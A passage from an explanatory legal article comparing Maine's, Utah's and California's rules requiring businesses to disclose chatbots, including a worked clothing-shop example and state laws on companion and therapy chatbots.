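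## How does it compare with the rules of Utah and California?

Maine requires a notice whenever a bot may mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. Utah usually requires one only if the customer asks, and California's general bot law applies only to people who use a bot to deceive on purpose. A shop that gives no notice when its sales bot happens to seem human breaks Maine's rule, but probably not Utah's or California's.

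### California's 2018 bot law

California's S.B. 1001 passed in 2018 and took effect on July 1, 2019. According to Mondaq's *California's new bot law prohibits use of undeclared bots*, no other state had a law of this kind. It forbids using a bot online "with the intent to mislead the other person about its artificial identity". Under the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, the purpose must also be to knowingly deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to promote a sale or influence a vote.

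The content requirement could defeat some obvious cases. Suppose a shop deliberately passes its bot off as a person, but everything the bot tells customers about its sweaters is true. The shop has misled them about the bot's identity, but arguably not about the content of its messages. A prosecutor could answer that a claim to be human is itself content, but the law's wording doesn't settle the question.

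Disclosing the bot is a complete defense if the disclosure is clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform people that they are dealing with a bot.

California's law defines a bot as an automated online account whose actions or posts are all, or substantially all, not the result of a person. That definition fits a fake social media profile better than a shop's chat window, which may not be an "account". *I Am Robot* (2019), an update from the law firm Perkins Coie, warned only that businesses using chatbots online "may be affected". Maine's law covers a bot that talks to customers only by telephone, but California's does not.

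S.B. 1001 contains no penalty and gives consumers no right to sue. Mondaq expected regulators and private plaintiffs to try to enforce it through California's unfair competition law, which treats a breach of another statute as unfair competition. Public prosecutors can seek up to $2,500 per violation under that law. Private plaintiffs can sue only if they have lost money or property, and they can get an injunction or their money back but not damages.

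California considered replacing this rule with a broader one. *Assembly Bill No. 410* (LegiScan, 2025) would have required a bot to identify itself when it first communicates with someone, and to answer truthfully if asked. It would have covered any bot that a reasonable person could believe was human, whether or not it was selling anything, with a penalty of $1,000 per violation. A committee shelved the bill in August 2025, which left the intent requirement in place.

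### Utah's rule on asking

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act, S.B. 149, passed in March 2024 and took effect on May 1, according to Burgher Gray's *The New Frontier of Consumer Protection Law* (2024). It required businesses to disclose their use of generative AI to customers who asked. People in regulated occupations, which require a state license or certification, had to disclose it at the start of every consumer interaction, according to Davis Polk's *Utah scales back reach of generative AI consumer protection law*.

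Utah narrowed both duties in 2025 through S.B. 226. Under the current text, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Utah Legislature, 2025), a customer must make "a clear and unambiguous request" to know whether they are dealing with a human or AI. "Are you a real person?" would surely qualify, but "Have you worked there long?" probably would not, even if the customer is trying to find out the same thing.

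People in regulated occupations now have to disclose AI without being asked only in "high-risk" interactions. These involve collecting sensitive information, such as health, financial or biometric data, or giving personal advice that someone could reasonably rely on for a significant decision. Legal, medical, financial and mental health advice all count. They must disclose it aloud at the start of a spoken interaction, or in writing before a written one begins. A clothing shop doesn't have this duty even if its bot collects financial data, because selling clothes is not a regulated occupation.

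S.B. 226 also created a safe harbor. Utah can't bring an enforcement action over the disclosure rules if the bot clearly and conspicuously identifies itself as generative AI, as not human, or as an "artificial intelligence assistant", both at the outset and throughout the interaction. Utah's consumer protection division can also make rules on which forms of disclosure qualify, so businesses there may eventually have examples to copy. Maine's statute doesn't include any approved wording for the disclosure.

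The Utah law covers only generative AI, which it defines as a system trained on data that produces unscripted, humanlike output with little or no human oversight. A bot that picks canned replies by keyword is therefore exempt in Utah but not in Maine. For the bank employee who sends replies drafted by AI, whether Maine's law applies depends on what the customer would believe, while in Utah the amount of human oversight matters too. Utah's rule probably doesn't apply if the employee really reviews each reply, but it might if the employee approves forty at once without reading them.

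The law firm Alston & Bird notes that Utah's rules exclude sales of securities and insurance. Maine's law has no such exclusion, so a health insurer's sales chatbot could need a notice in Maine but not in Utah.

Utah amended the law again in 2026, changing only the definitions and the section that stops a business from defending itself by blaming the AI. The disclosure duties, safe harbor and fines date from 2025. The rules are now in chapter 77 of Title 13, though older guides may cite chapter 75, where the Utah Legislature's *S.B. 226* (2025) placed them. Legislators also moved the 2024 act's automatic repeal date from May 2025 to July 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025). Maine's chatbot law has no expiry date.

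It is less clear whether customers can sue in Utah. A&O Shearman's *Utah's AI Consumer Transparency Law* found no private right of action in the 2024 version, and the current chapter doesn't create one directly. But under the chapter, a breach also violates the state's Consumer Sales Practices Act, which lets a consumer who suffers a loss sue for actual damages or $2,000, whichever is greater. A customer who suffers a loss can therefore reasonably argue that they have a right to sue.

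### The three rules side by side

The California column covers the 2018 bot law, not the state's later rules for companion chatbots.

| | Maine | Utah | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | The technology may lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human | The customer clearly asks, or a regulated occupation uses AI in a high-risk interaction | Someone uses an undisclosed bot to deceive |
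| Intent | Not required, except for a civil penalty | Not required | Required, as to both identity and content |
| Transactions covered | Trade and commerce with a consumer | Consumer transactions and regulated services | Online sales of goods or services, and attempts to influence votes |
| Form of notice | Clear and conspicuous, with no set time | No set form when a customer asks; spoken at the start or written beforehand in high-risk interactions | Clear, conspicuous and reasonably designed to inform |
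| Enforcer | Attorney general | Division of Consumer Protection, with the attorney general as its lawyer | Public prosecutors, through the unfair competition law |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 per intentional violation | $2,500 per violation, or $5,000 for violating an order | $2,500 per violation, through the unfair competition law |
| Private suits | Yes, for a loss on a household purchase | Probably, for a loss, through the Consumer Sales Practices Act | Not directly, but possible through the unfair competition law after a loss |

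### One sale in three states

Suppose a vendor supplied the clothing shop's chatbot, Emily, with its name and photograph already chosen. The shop's owner never considered whether customers would take Emily for a person. A customer chats with Emily, buys a sweater and never asks whether Emily is a person.

In Maine, the shop is almost certainly in breach. Because it didn't intend to mislead and the customer lost nothing, the likely result is only that the shop adds a line of text to its chat window.

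In Utah, the shop has not broken the disclosure rule, because the customer didn't ask and the shop isn't in a regulated occupation. If another customer typed "are you a bot?" and Emily claimed to be human, the shop would break the rule and could be fined up to $2,500. It would be no defense that the software had made up the answer.

California's bot law doesn't apply either, because the owner had no intent to deceive. If the owner later learned that customers believed Emily was real, and kept the photograph because it helped sales, that would be some evidence of an intent to mislead them about Emily's identity. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the owner did this to deceive them about the content of the conversation. The case would be much stronger if the owner had told the bot to invent stories about washing its own sweaters.

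The shop could still face a claim in Utah or California under general consumer protection law. Utah's chapter expressly preserves other remedies. But the state or the customer would have to argue that the practice was deceptive, much as in Maine before 2025.

A retailer that sells in all three states can handle most of the differences between their rules with one notice. Displaying a line such as "AI assistant, not a person" prominently above the chat for as long as it lasts should satisfy Maine's rule, qualify the retailer for Utah's safe harbor and give it a defense in California.

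### What can be said for each trigger

Maine's rule protects customers who don't think to ask whether they're talking to a bot. A customer who is convinced that Emily is a person has no reason to ask, so a rule that depends on asking gives the least protection to the people the bot has fooled most thoroughly. But Maine's rule also makes businesses guess what a reasonable consumer would believe.

Utah's rule is clearer for businesses. A chat log will usually show whether the customer asked and what the bot replied. Customers who don't care what they are talking to don't have to read a notice, and businesses don't lose sales to people who dislike bots. That loss can be large, as the sales-call experiment by Luo, Tong and colleagues showed.

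But when a licensed professional uses AI to give medical or legal advice, Utah requires disclosure even if the customer doesn't ask. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that anyone who cares will ask. A better defense of Utah's approach is that mistaking a chatbot for a person rarely does much harm when someone is buying a sweater, but can when they are getting medical advice.

Because California's law requires intent, it doesn't cover honest mistakes. That caution makes sense in a law that also covers election messages, since a broad duty to label political speech would raise harder First Amendment questions than a required notice in a shop's chat window. For sales, though, the requirement rewards owners who avoid thinking about whether their customers believe the chatbot is human. Evidence of intent is also likely to be in a company's internal messages, which a prosecutor may not be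 able to get without first opening an investigation.

Maine's disclosure trigger is the best of the three for ordinary shoppers, and compliance costs businesses little. Maine could keep that trigger and add a safe harbor like Utah's, which would remove some of the guesswork about what a notice must include.

### Companion chatbots and children

A disclosure rule doesn't control how a bot behaves once the user knows it's a bot. States have begun to regulate that behavior separately, especially for companion chatbots, which sustain a humanlike relationship with the user.

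California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), signed in October, starts with a disclosure rule much like Maine's. The operator of a companion chatbot must give a clear and conspicuous notice if a reasonable person "would be misled" into thinking the chatbot is human. That standard is slightly harder to meet than Maine's "may mislead". S.B. 243 also excludes bots used only for customer service, so it doesn't cover Emily.

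California's law also requires more than disclosure. An operator can't let its chatbot engage with users unless it has a protocol to prevent content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services. For users it knows are minors, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. An injured user can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, while Maine's chatbot law sets no fixed sum.

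California added two laws on September 10, 2026. One of them, S.B. 1119 or "Adam's Law", is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after using ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the bill (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). Its main requirements take effect on July 1, 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), operators that admit children must by default limit them to one hour per session and two hours a day, and only a parent can change those limits. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop their bots from claiming to be human or conscious, expressing romantic interest in a child, or encouraging a child to rely on them for emotional support.

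When a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the statute requires an operator either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or to connect the child directly to a crisis helpline. Lecher writes that operators will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects such a threat, but the statute lets them choose the helpline instead. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one.

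S.B. 1119 also deletes S.B. 243's special rules for known minors, including the three-hour reminders. The deletion has no delayed start date, so under California's usual timetable it takes effect on January 1, 2027, six months before most of the new protections. On a literal reading, children will during those months have only the protections that apply to all users, such as the suicide protocol. The gap looks like a drafting error.

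Until January 1, 2031, the other new law bans the manufacture and sale of toys that contain companion chatbots. The ban covers products made for children under 16 to play with, according to GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026).

Maine considered stricter rules for children. LD 2162, as introduced in January 2026, would have barred minors from using social AI companions or any chatbot with "human-like features", and required operators to verify users' ages. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate and Prevent Children's Access to Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2026) lists features such as claiming to have emotions, using excessive praise to build attachment, and impersonating a real person. It would have exempted therapy chatbots only under certain conditions, including a prescription and monitoring by a licensed professional.

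The bill had no general exemption for customer service. If Emily claimed to have worn a sweater for a year, that could suggest the bot was human. Even with a notice, the shop would then have had to keep minors away from the bot or give them a plainer version. The attorney general could have sought up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if it was intentional, and minors could have sued too. The bill died in the Senate when the Legislature adjourned in April 2026, according to LegiScan (2026).

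Twelve states, not including Maine or Utah, had passed companion chatbot laws by September 1, 2026, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All of those laws except Hawaii's exempt business chatbots or other narrow uses, so they generally don't cover a shop's sales bot, which laws like Maine's do. More chatbot laws may follow, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states that year.

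### Chatbots that offer therapy

Maine and Utah have both passed laws on AI and mental health, but they take different approaches. Utah's 2025 law, H.B. 452, allows mental health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI before a user can start, again if the user returns after more than seven days, and whenever the user asks. It also restricts advertising during conversations and the sale or sharing of users' health information.

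Maine's 2026 law, LD 2082 (also numbered HP 1397), puts tighter limits on the service itself. According to the law firm Orrick, its effective date is July 14, 2026, and it bars anyone from advertising or offering therapy through an internet-based AI system unless a licensed professional provides the services. The professional can't let the AI make therapeutic decisions on its own or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients, and must review any treatment plan it produces. The law exempts approved research and some federally authorized uses.

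Licensed therapists in Maine can still use AI for administrative and supplementary work if they take full responsibility for it. To record or transcribe a session with AI, they must explain its use in writing and get the client's consent. A breach may violate the Unfair Trade Practices Act, as a breach of the chatbot law does, and may also lead to discipline from the licensing board.

A company that sells an AI therapist in Maine therefore can't comply with LD 2082 just by telling clients that the therapist is software. That addresses part of Kuhn's worry about bots replacing licensed professionals, which the chatbot law could not. But LD 2082 applies to services advertised or offered as therapy, so it probably doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot that people turn to for comfort on their own.
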